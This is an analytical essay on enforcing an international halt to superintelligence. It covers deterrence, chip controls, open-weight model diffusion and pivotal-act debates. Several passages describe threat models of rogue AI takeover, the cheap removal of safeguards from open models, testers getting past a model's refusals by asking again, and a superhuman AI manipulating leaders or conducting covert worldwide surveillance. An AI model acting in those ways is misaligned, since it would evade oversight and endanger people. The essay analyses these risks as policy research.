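Their main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. They recommend that governments make the stages of escalation clear to each other and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to let each other inspect their projects, so that a state can see when it has no reason to attack.

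MAIM works only if a state can detect an attempt in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that it could. A spy can learn little about algorithms by counting data centres, and a breakthrough could happen without any new construction. A state might then miss a real attempt, or attack because it imagined one. If the recursion takes weeks, it might end before governments agree on the evidence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that deterrence doesn't need perfect knowledge, and that states can learn more through espionage and agreed verification. This is fairly convincing for projects that occupy huge data centres and employ thousands of people, any of whom might leak information, but it may not hold in the long run because the compute requirement is falling.

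*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM also requires the leading projects to have security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. A project cannot easily let in China's best hackers while keeping out everyone else's. A company that improves its security to prevent theft, as every government urges it to, also makes sabotage harder and MAIM less stable. Formal inspections would let rivals monitor the project without hacking it, but would not give them a way to stop it.

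The danger of escalation is harder to answer. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after it is attacked, and neither side gains by striking first. Under MAIM, a state is supposed to strike first, against a country that has attacked nobody. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) and doubted that MAIM would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise rates the risk of war in such a world as high, though it rates the risk of misuse as low.

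A simple calculation shows when a government would carry out the threat. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project ends in disaster for that government, and *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it. Let *e* be the chance that sabotage leads to a major war. If the disaster would cost *D* and the war *W*, sabotage makes sense when

*s* × *q* × *D* > *e* × *W*

If *q* is 30 percent, *s* is 50 percent, and the disaster and the war would be equally bad, the government should act only when the chance of war is below 15 percent. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on the United States or China almost certainly would not. Supporters of MAIM can correctly reply that *q* will rise as AI improves, and that governments have tolerated a great deal of hacking without going to war. However, Stuxnet suggests that quiet attacks often delay a project only briefly, and by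 the time *q* is high enough to justify an overt attack, the project may be nearly finished.

MAIM also assumes that every government believes in superintelligence. In 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing acts as if it expects to lose its independence to the other's AI laboratory. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build AGI. A state with that view has little reason to risk a war over American training runs, and American companies have little reason to fear that it will.

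### A small holdout against the United States and China

The coalition could cut off chips, rented computing power and trade to a state without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector, and bomb its data centre if that failed. A project with 6,600 H100s would draw about seven megawatts, and a government that refused to admit inspectors would have difficulty denying that it was hiding something.

Past failures to stop weak states from getting nuclear weapons often had a political cause. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) describes "sheltered pursuit", in which a great power tolerates a country's nuclear programme because it needs that country for something else. The United States shielded Pakistan while Pakistan was helping to arm the resistance to the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and China protected North Korea from the harshest pressure. With both powers in the coalition, a holdout would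 have few potential protectors.

The superpowers have tried limited cooperation before. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, several governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the test. It then secretly built six bombs. The pressure stopped the test, but nobody kept it up long enough to end the programme. South Africa's own leaders ended it a decade later, when their security and politics had changed.

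A state's size is a poor guide to how easily it could be stopped. North Korea has a tiny economy, but it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul, so bombing its data centres could start a war that kills millions. Russia has a far larger arsenal and little capacity to make advanced chips. Against both, the coalition would have to rely on restricting their supply of chips, and some would still get through. This might work as long as a dangerous system needs tens of thousands of chips. It would fail if a few hundred became enough, which the research ban would have to prevent.

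Ordinary means seem enough to stop most small states for some years, if the coalition stays united, starts early and is willing to use force. None of these conditions is technical, and the history of sanctions gives little reason to expect all of them to hold for decades.

### A great power that refuses

No outside power has ever forced a great power to give up a nuclear programme. American officials discussed attacking Soviet facilities in the late 1940s but never did. In 1963, President Kennedy's government sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's programme, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The Soviets were not interested, President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Attacking China would be far more dangerous now than it would have been before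 that test, when the country was poor and isolated and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Even if denied foreign chips, China could also train models far above the proposed limits. The low estimate for Huawei's output in 2026 is 62,000 B300-equivalents, or about 140,000 H100-equivalents, since a B300 is somewhat more than twice as fast as an H100. Running at 40 percent of full speed, that year's chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about five hours. They could perform 10²⁷, the highest limit among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in about seven months. A complete embargo on chip-making machines, spare parts and memory would hurt China more over several years, as existing equipment wore out, but it would also give China a stronger reason to finish developing its own.

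The United States and China can hurt each other economically, but neither has shown that it can make the other give up something it considers vital. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers of cars, weapons and electronics need. Three weeks later it suspended them for a year in a truce under which the United States also suspended some of its own restrictions.

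The great power that refuses could just as well be the United States. It has the leading developers and most of the chips, and its government opposes new international bodies to oversee AI. But it depends on chip suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose governments could in principle slow American AI more than American controls have slowed China's. All three rely on the United States for their defence, however, so it is hard to imagine them trying.

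Ordinary means short of war could delay a great power, probably by months and at best by a few years, but could not stop one that was determined to continue. The delay might matter if the rest of the world used it to strengthen its defences or change the holdout's mind. Military strikes might lengthen the delay, but on present evidence few governments would accept the risk of nuclear war.

The remaining option is for the state to consent, which governments sometimes do out of fear. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most missile defences because each worried that the other might use them to escape retaliation in a nuclear war. Superintelligence could also let a state escape retaliation, so two frightened governments might have a similar reason to forgo it. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States, by then much the stronger of the two, withdrew.

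## What can be done about firms and users of open-weight models?

A government can stop a firm on its own territory without risking a war, provided it is willing to and the firm can't move to a more permissive country. People who download open-weight models are also subject to some government's laws, but officials don't know who most of them are and can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

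### Can a firm escape its government?

In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared the model's use in hacking and terrorism. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government allowed the model back once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards. A government can therefore stop a leading company's product quickly and without a treaty. But that ban covered release, and a halt to AI development would also have to cover training, which companies do out of public view. A government that looks only at finished products may not learn of a dangerous system until after a company has built it.

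A company that dislikes the law could try to move abroad. Its model would be easy to transfer, since a trillion parameters at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could send in a little over two hours. But the data centre would have to stay behind, and the new host would need to supply chips, buildings and power. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. A firm that moved to another member country would face the same ban, and one that moved outside the coalition would be in a country that members were trying to keep chips out of. It might also lose its richest customers, because foreign companies comply when the United States tells them to block American users, according to Astral Codex Ten.

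Governments could therefore probably stop firms if they wanted to, but in 2026 they were mostly encouraging open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some leading closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

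China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to its best models. Such limits would slow the spread of new models, whatever the motive. Training costs might also slow it. The latest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion.

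### How far behind are open-weight models?

One way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of AI ability on 3 December 2026. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

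On Epoch AI's own index, the best open models trailed by an average of four months from January 2026. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though followers tend to slow as they run out of things to copy.

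The gap looks wider in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on short exercises and on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by four months on the short exercises and by almost seven on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the next version, GLM-5.3.

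| Measure | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| General index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| General index (Epoch AI) | Average of the leaders | 4 |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Open models as a group | 4.4 |
| Short hacking exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

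All these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap to the true frontier is larger than they show. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects what its makers wanted to test at the time.

AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. An early answer came in September. The House report says an American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, which makes GLM, could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

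American companies use these models widely. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the House investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The three companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The investigators found that companies choose such models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Airbnb says that most of its AI comes from the United States. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, was processing 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

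Modified copies are harder to count. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A company can rename a derivative and build it into a product without saying where it came from. A government that decided one of these models was too dangerous could order Hugging Face to remove it and forbid businesses to use it, but it could not find the copies on private machines.

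### Running, modifying and training

Users could run the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, on the chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters need 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and the draft would leave up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Halving the limit to eight chips wouldn't prevent this either, because developers can often compress parameters to half a byte with little loss of quality. A limit on chips does restrict how many copies a user can run at once, which matters for a large campaign of fraud or hacking but not for someone who only needs good advice from one copy.

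Running a model is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused to help with short hacking exercises, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again.

A user can also modify a model, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The House report puts the price of removing safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, or about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations at 40 percent of full speed. That is about a third of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft, and sixteen H100s could do the work in under a week. According to the law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed,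 would have treated a modified model as a new one only if the modification took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about eight thousand times what $5,000 buys.

Neither running a model nor removing its safeguards makes it much more intelligent. If the main powers agree to stop before anyone has built superintelligence, no model that anyone already has will be superintelligent, and a holdout who wants one will have to train a model stronger than any yet released. Training one takes far more computing power than running a model or removing its safeguards, so limits on chips work best in this case. At 40 percent of full speed, sixteen H100s would need well over a decade to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024.

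Heavy post-training falls between modifying a model and training a stronger one. MIRI's draft would ban it above 10²³ operations, but at the same speed sixteen H100s could reach that level in about six months with no inspector present. On some tests, early reasoning models gained as much from post-training as from a tenfold increase in compute. A skilled group might therefore secretly make a released model much more capable. Nothing so far suggests that post-training alone would produce superintelligence, but nobody has shown where the gains end.

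A released model may already be enough for a terrorist or a criminal. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so methods borrowed from nuclear inspection no longer suffice. This is largely right about running a model, but building the weapons still requires materials and equipment that governments can monitor.

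### If a released model can do research

Running a model that can do AI research is also a way to build a better one, which is why Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone trains such a model.

It may be late for that, since by August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little human supervision. If open models stay three to seven months behind, users could download a comparable model during 2027. That might take longer if Anthropic relied on unreleased models, or if the work depended on tools and data that only a large company has.

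A rough calculation suggests that a small group with 16 H100s could run more than a hundred copies of a model such as Ergo, each writing 50 tokens a second. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes roughly 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations. The chips could in theory produce 58,000 tokens a second, and the estimate assumes that practical bottlenecks cut this to a tenth. The copies could work as fast researchers, but the group would have no chips left to test their ideas. That would prevent most large experiments, although nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study needed almost no computing.

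Ten thousand such groups would own 160,000 H100s between them, in scattered clusters too small to train a leading model together. They could still try thousands of ideas in parallel and post the good ones online, where the other groups and any holdout with more chips could use them. A research ban would make this illegal and slow it by driving the work off public websites. But enforcing the ban would require reading what people ask their own computers to do, and no proposal for chip inspections includes that. Each new release therefore reduces what a future agreement can control, even if the released model is harmless by itself.

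### When small groups can cause a catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, banning physics would only delay the discovery by others, and no government could remove all the glass and metal, so sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

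Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

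Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, and Bostrom thinks there may be more than one such person per million, or over 8,000 worldwide. The police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom's example of how to do this is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 percent of world output.

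Bostrom does not recommend building this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he says nobody should be confident that it is false, and he deliberately sets aside most of the arguments against surveillance and world government. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns about relying too heavily on governance.

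AI does not yet meet Bostrom's description, because training a leading model takes equipment that few people have. It would come closer as the number of capable people grew. Suppose one capable person in a million would deliberately use AI for mass killing. Among ten thousand capable people there would probably be none, but among a hundred million there would be about a hundred. The numbers are worse for superintelligence, because someone could end civilisation by building it with mistaken confidence, which is much more common than wanting to end civilisation. If one capable person in a thousand would try to build it, there would be about ten such people among ten thousand.

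In the earlier example of a system that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, a single gaming computer could train it in a year after about ten years of threefold annual progress, or five years of tenfold progress. But the danger would start sooner. Bostrom points out that a technology can be dangerous without being very easy to use if one success is disastrous enough, such as a germ that could kill billions and would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. By that standard, the world becomes vulnerable roughly when sixteen H100s are enough to train the system, since thousands of organisations can afford $500,000. In this example, that would take about six years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

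Governments could delay universal surveillance by controlling the equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. MIRI's draft would similarly move large AI clusters to monitored sites, where their owners could still use them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why this gets harder with time. She imagines nuclear weapons that need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because all soil contains a trace of it. Slowing algorithmic progress would help a great deal. If algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, the gaming computer in the example would take 44 years to become dangerous.

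### Preparing for the spread

Toner would rather put most of the effort into defence. A rule can target the most advanced systems at any given time, which stay expensive enough for governments to track. It can also target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, but that ability quickly becomes cheap. Toner therefore treats the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what is coming and can prepare.

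For cyberattacks, governments could use that period to train the operators of critical infrastructure, add the best AI to common defensive software and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they could screen DNA orders, improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many germs. Toner offers these as examples and also supports delaying open releases for a year or two to lengthen the period. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued similarly that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and also blocks its good uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls were extremely costly even though enriched uranium gave enforcers a physical bottleneck.

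MIRI's team doubts that defence can keep up with threats such as biological weapons. Scher and colleagues add that even where defences would eventually work, attackers may strike before those defences are ready. For example, it may be possible to secure all important software, but AI will probably be able to attack it before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also produce entirely new kinds of weapon, and they think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one dangerous technology would defeat every defence.

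Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to the warning about timing. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. AISI had put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind the closed models on short hacking exercises and further behind on long attacks. If the attacker used that model or an older one, the banks could have spent the preceding months testing their defences with a better model. Most hospitals and water companies are less well prepared than large banks, which have money and strict regulators.

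The breaches are also a reason to keep preparing. The banks survived, and other institutions can learn from what happened, as societies usually have when adapting to new crimes. Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says such systems can fend off millions of attacks. A critic quoted in the same Next Web article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

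Preparation seems the better main strategy against hacking, since nobody can recall released models and most of the damage is recoverable. It is less dependable against biological weapons, because a single failure could kill millions, so governments would do well to restrict the materials needed to make them as well as delay the most capable models. Toner explicitly does not claim that adaptation would protect people from a superintelligence that escapes control. But a holdout would have to train such a system first, and training is what chip limits can best prevent.

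A halt would also give defenders much more time than the three to seven months they get now. Suppose the best closed model when the halt began had taken 10²⁶ operations to train, and nobody could train above 10²⁴. Open developers could not match that model until methods had become a hundred times more efficient, which would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year and two years if it rose tenfold each year. This delay would depend on the companies keeping their best models secret, because a single theft or leak could end it immediately.

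## What would superhuman AI add, and how much of it would be needed?

Stopping every holdout requires finding hidden chips, disabling them and keeping their owners from getting more. It also requires persuading or paying reluctant governments to join, and defending against whatever a holdout builds anyway. People can do parts of this work today, and a large supply of roughly human-level AI labour would help with most of it. The table gives a rough judgement of where superhuman AI would make a difference.

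| Task | People with present tools | Many human-level AI workers | AI beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden chips | Can find most large sites, few small ones | Could search far more records and images | Might find small sites by breaking into phones and cameras everywhere |
| Disabling them | Can destroy a known site, at some risk of war | Could run many more cyberattacks | Might destroy chips without knowing where they are |
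| Preventing replacements | Can control the few factories | Could audit factories and sales more closely | Adds little until ordinary computers are enough |
| Persuading or paying governments | Sometimes succeed | Could supply evidence, monitoring and some wealth | Might supply enormous wealth, or manipulate people |
| Defending against a holdout's AI | Can handle weak systems | Could repair software and watch for attacks | Probably necessary if the holdout's AI is superhuman |

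### Finding hidden chips

Satellite images already help monitor large AI projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, with what companies and officials had announced, and found discrepancies. Human analysts can study only a limited number of sites this way. A hundred thousand AI analysts could repeatedly check every large building on Earth and compare the images with electricity bills and customs records.

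False alarms would soon become the bottleneck. Suppose a country has two million buildings that could hold a hundred H100s, and the AI wrongly flags 1 percent of the ones that don't. Inspectors would have about 20,000 buildings to visit, but MIRI's draft allows at most twenty challenge inspections per country each year. To keep false alarms down to twenty, the AI could wrongly flag only about one building in 100,000.

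Holdouts could use AI too, for example to forge records or disguise a site. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in a RAND report on how AI could change warfare, treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic military competitions. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception, which suggests they don't expect the finders to win easily.

A superhuman AI analyst would notice patterns that people miss, but it could not recover information that nobody recorded. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so they would be hard to identify from an electricity bill. To find clusters of that size, the enforcers would need better data. A superhuman AI hacker might collect it from phones and cameras in every country without permission, which no human spy agency could do. This would amount to secret surveillance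 of the whole world.

### Disabling chips and preventing new ones

Governments can bomb a data centre once they know where it is. Cyberattacks are less dangerous, but they have rarely changed the course of a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on them, and that AI will relieve this shortage. Sulmeyer also identifies two other limits and expects AI to affect the three unequally. Relieving the shortage would help enforcers attack more often, but a holdout could still restore its model from a saved copy.

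Governments could arrange in advance a way to disable chips that their owners have declared. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests letting each superpower control kill switches on the other's new data centres. Alternatively, he suggests that the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. These arrangements don't require AI, but they wouldn't affect chips that a holdout has hidden.

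Disabling chips in unknown locations is much harder, because existing methods that reach everywhere also damage everything else. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to a hostile AI that has spread around the world. Governments could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. All three have uncertain prospects and could do enormous damage. Shutting down the internet would probably achieve even less against a secret laboratory, which can train its model offline. By comparison, Yudkowsky's imaginary chip-eating machines would find and destroy the chips in one operation without disrupting hospitals. Nobody can build anything like them, so disabling hidden chips is the clearest case where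 enforcers would need superhuman engineering.

But destroying every chip once would not be enough, because factories would keep making more. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that the United States alone would get about 15.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, factories produce the equivalent of sixteen H100s about every half minute. In twelve days, they could replace the 500,000 that China hides in the AI Futures Project's scenario. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* adds that the enforcers would also have to deal with any future hardware that can run AI. It cites a later version of Yudkowsky's example, in which the AI subtly alters all GPUs so that nobody can use them to create AGI. Any new factory would start producing unaltered chips as soon as it opened.

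Only a few factories make advanced chips, so people are already well placed to control the supply of replacement chips. Superhuman AI would add little to that control as long as a dangerous system needs such chips. If ordinary computers become sufficient, enforcers would have to monitor or destroy billions of devices that people use for other purposes, which no human institution could plausibly do.

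### Persuading governments and defending against failures

Governments may refuse to join because they expect to gain more from a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a halt can still serve a state's own interest, depending on factors such as its capacity and the size and uncertainty of the winner's advantage. Suppose a government values a mutual halt at 1, winning a race at 3, losing it at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. With an even chance of winning, a race that avoids catastrophe is worth 1.6 on average. The government should therefore prefer the halt if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 37.5 percent, but it will race if it thinks the chance is 10 percent.

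Evidence about the danger could change a government's policy without anyone forcing it to. Human-level AI could help researchers produce that evidence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI might also help states monitor an agreement and make binding commitments. A superhuman AI could perhaps offer each holdout a cure for cancer or a much larger economy. It might also be able to manipulate a country's leaders or voters into agreeing, but a treaty reached that way would be fragile because a government that discovered the manipulation would have good reason to leave.

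Defence depends most directly on what the holdout has built. If its AI is no better than existing models, the members of an agreement have many more copies of similar models and can use them to repair software and look for intruders. They would still need human preparation. RAND simulated a meeting of the US National Security Council about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and its report *Infinite Potential* states that working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. RAND also proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and learn to counter rivals' new weapons, whoever leads the AI race.

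If the holdout's AI is superhuman, people with ordinary tools are unlikely to hold it off, and even strong defensive AI might not be enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defenders must obey the law while a hostile AI need not, and that winning in one field may let the attacker break the defences in all the others. If defenders had a 95 percent chance of blocking each of ten separate routes to a takeover, they would block all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a friendly AI enough to let it do what defence requires. Preventing such a system is therefore much safer than fighting it, so the question is again whether prevention requires overwhelming force.

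### Critch's case against planning to use force

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But Critch rejects the conclusion that the first laboratory with safe AGI should use it to destroy its competitors' hardware.

On this view, such a plan does much of its harm before anyone acts on it, and could make the race it is meant to end faster and more dangerous. The laboratory must hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and they will find it hard to work with outsiders or trust one another. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will take more risks to build AGI first. If the laboratory gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use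 it quickly, before somebody stops them.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, for use against an AI that has escaped or a country that is building one recklessly, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* develops this into an "AI immune system", in which states and companies secure the internet and install devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI. Different institutions would each build a part, and no single one would change the whole world at once.

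Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Other readers worried that software clever enough to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated enough for that AI to hack, and that a false alarm might lead to an attack on a building in China or Russia. These are good objections. Spreading the work over many institutions makes it less likely that any one of them seizes power, but an unwilling country would still face force from outside.

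Critch and his critics also disagreed about whether institutions would act. Critch thinks a company can demonstrate alarming abilities to influential outsiders, who will then help to regulate them. Critics replied that the world had still not banned research into making viruses more dangerous, even after biologists demonstrated how to do it. One critic thought a single laboratory's pivotal act was much more likely to succeed than joint action by all the major governments, even allowing for the hostility the act would provoke.

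That comparison seems too favourable to the laboratory. After it had destroyed the world's chips, every government would treat it as an enemy. Its AI would have to protect it from their armies and stop them from rebuilding the factories, possibly for decades, and it might end up governing much of the world. Another reader of Critch's post described a trade-off in which a plan with less political support needs more technical power. A coalition of states already has armies, courts and spies, so it would need superhuman AI only for the jobs those institutions can't do.

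### Christiano's slower routes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he names three ways aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period without one. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy", or untaken opportunities, that a rogue system would need to grow explosively. For example, a rogue AI might make money from an unexploited gap in a market or take over unsecured computers. If trustworthy AI has already closed the gap and secured the computers, the rogue AI has fewer ways to grow.

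This picture depends on AI becoming useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects that systems able to double the pace of AI research will also greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks people can check more of an AI's proposals than Yudkowsky does, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in nearly every field. The share of development work that AI now does at Anthropic fits the first expectation reasonably well, but rapid progress in building AI does not guarantee equal progress in making it safe.

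Christiano also argues that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could impose whatever political order it liked, and that states would be right to regard it as a threat to their existence. He says that choosing force over ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence that ordinary policy will fail. He doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident, though he agrees that "Don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy to achieve.

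None of these routes stops a determined holdout. Better alignment research does not help a developer who ignores it, and evidence does not persuade one who has already dismissed the danger. But the routes could still reduce the number of dangerous projects and the harm each one can do.

Suppose a hundred developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes at least one catastrophe almost certain. Evidence of risk persuades 70 of them to quit. Safe methods become cheap enough that 24 of the remaining 30 adopt them. Competition for resources halves the danger from the last six, to 5 percent each. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent, which is a large improvement but still a risk few people would call safe. With a thousand developers and the same proportions, sixty dangerous projects would remain and the chance would be about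 95 percent.

Christiano's routes therefore work much better while few people can build the system, and limits on chips could keep that number low. The routes are also hard to combine with a strict halt, because members who stop improving their AI will have weaker systems for securing computers and competing for resources. And a rogue system whose only goal was to release a virus might not need to grow explosively.

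### Better than people at one thing

Superhuman ability in a single field already exists. By late 2026, AI exceeds most experts in parts of mathematics and in finding software flaws. An AI-assisted proof has settled the Riemann hypothesis, and in April Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skill. Even so, no developer can stop another from training whatever models it wants.

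The hacking case is more informative because breaking into computers is at least relevant to stopping a rival. Within five months, even an open-weight model had caught up with Anthropic at building exploits. A longer lead would still have had limited effect. A stolen password can let someone delete files or shut down a machine, but the rival keeps its staff, its money and usually its backups. The rival can also use AI to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit.

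This is decent evidence that being better than people at something does not by itself give a developer overwhelming capability. Power depends on a developer's lead over its strongest opponent, and that lead was small. It is weaker evidence about what a large lead would do, because nobody used these models in an all-out attempt to disable other developers. Anthropic was subject to American law and showed no sign of wanting to try. A government with the same model, a year's lead and fewer scruples might have done much more damage.

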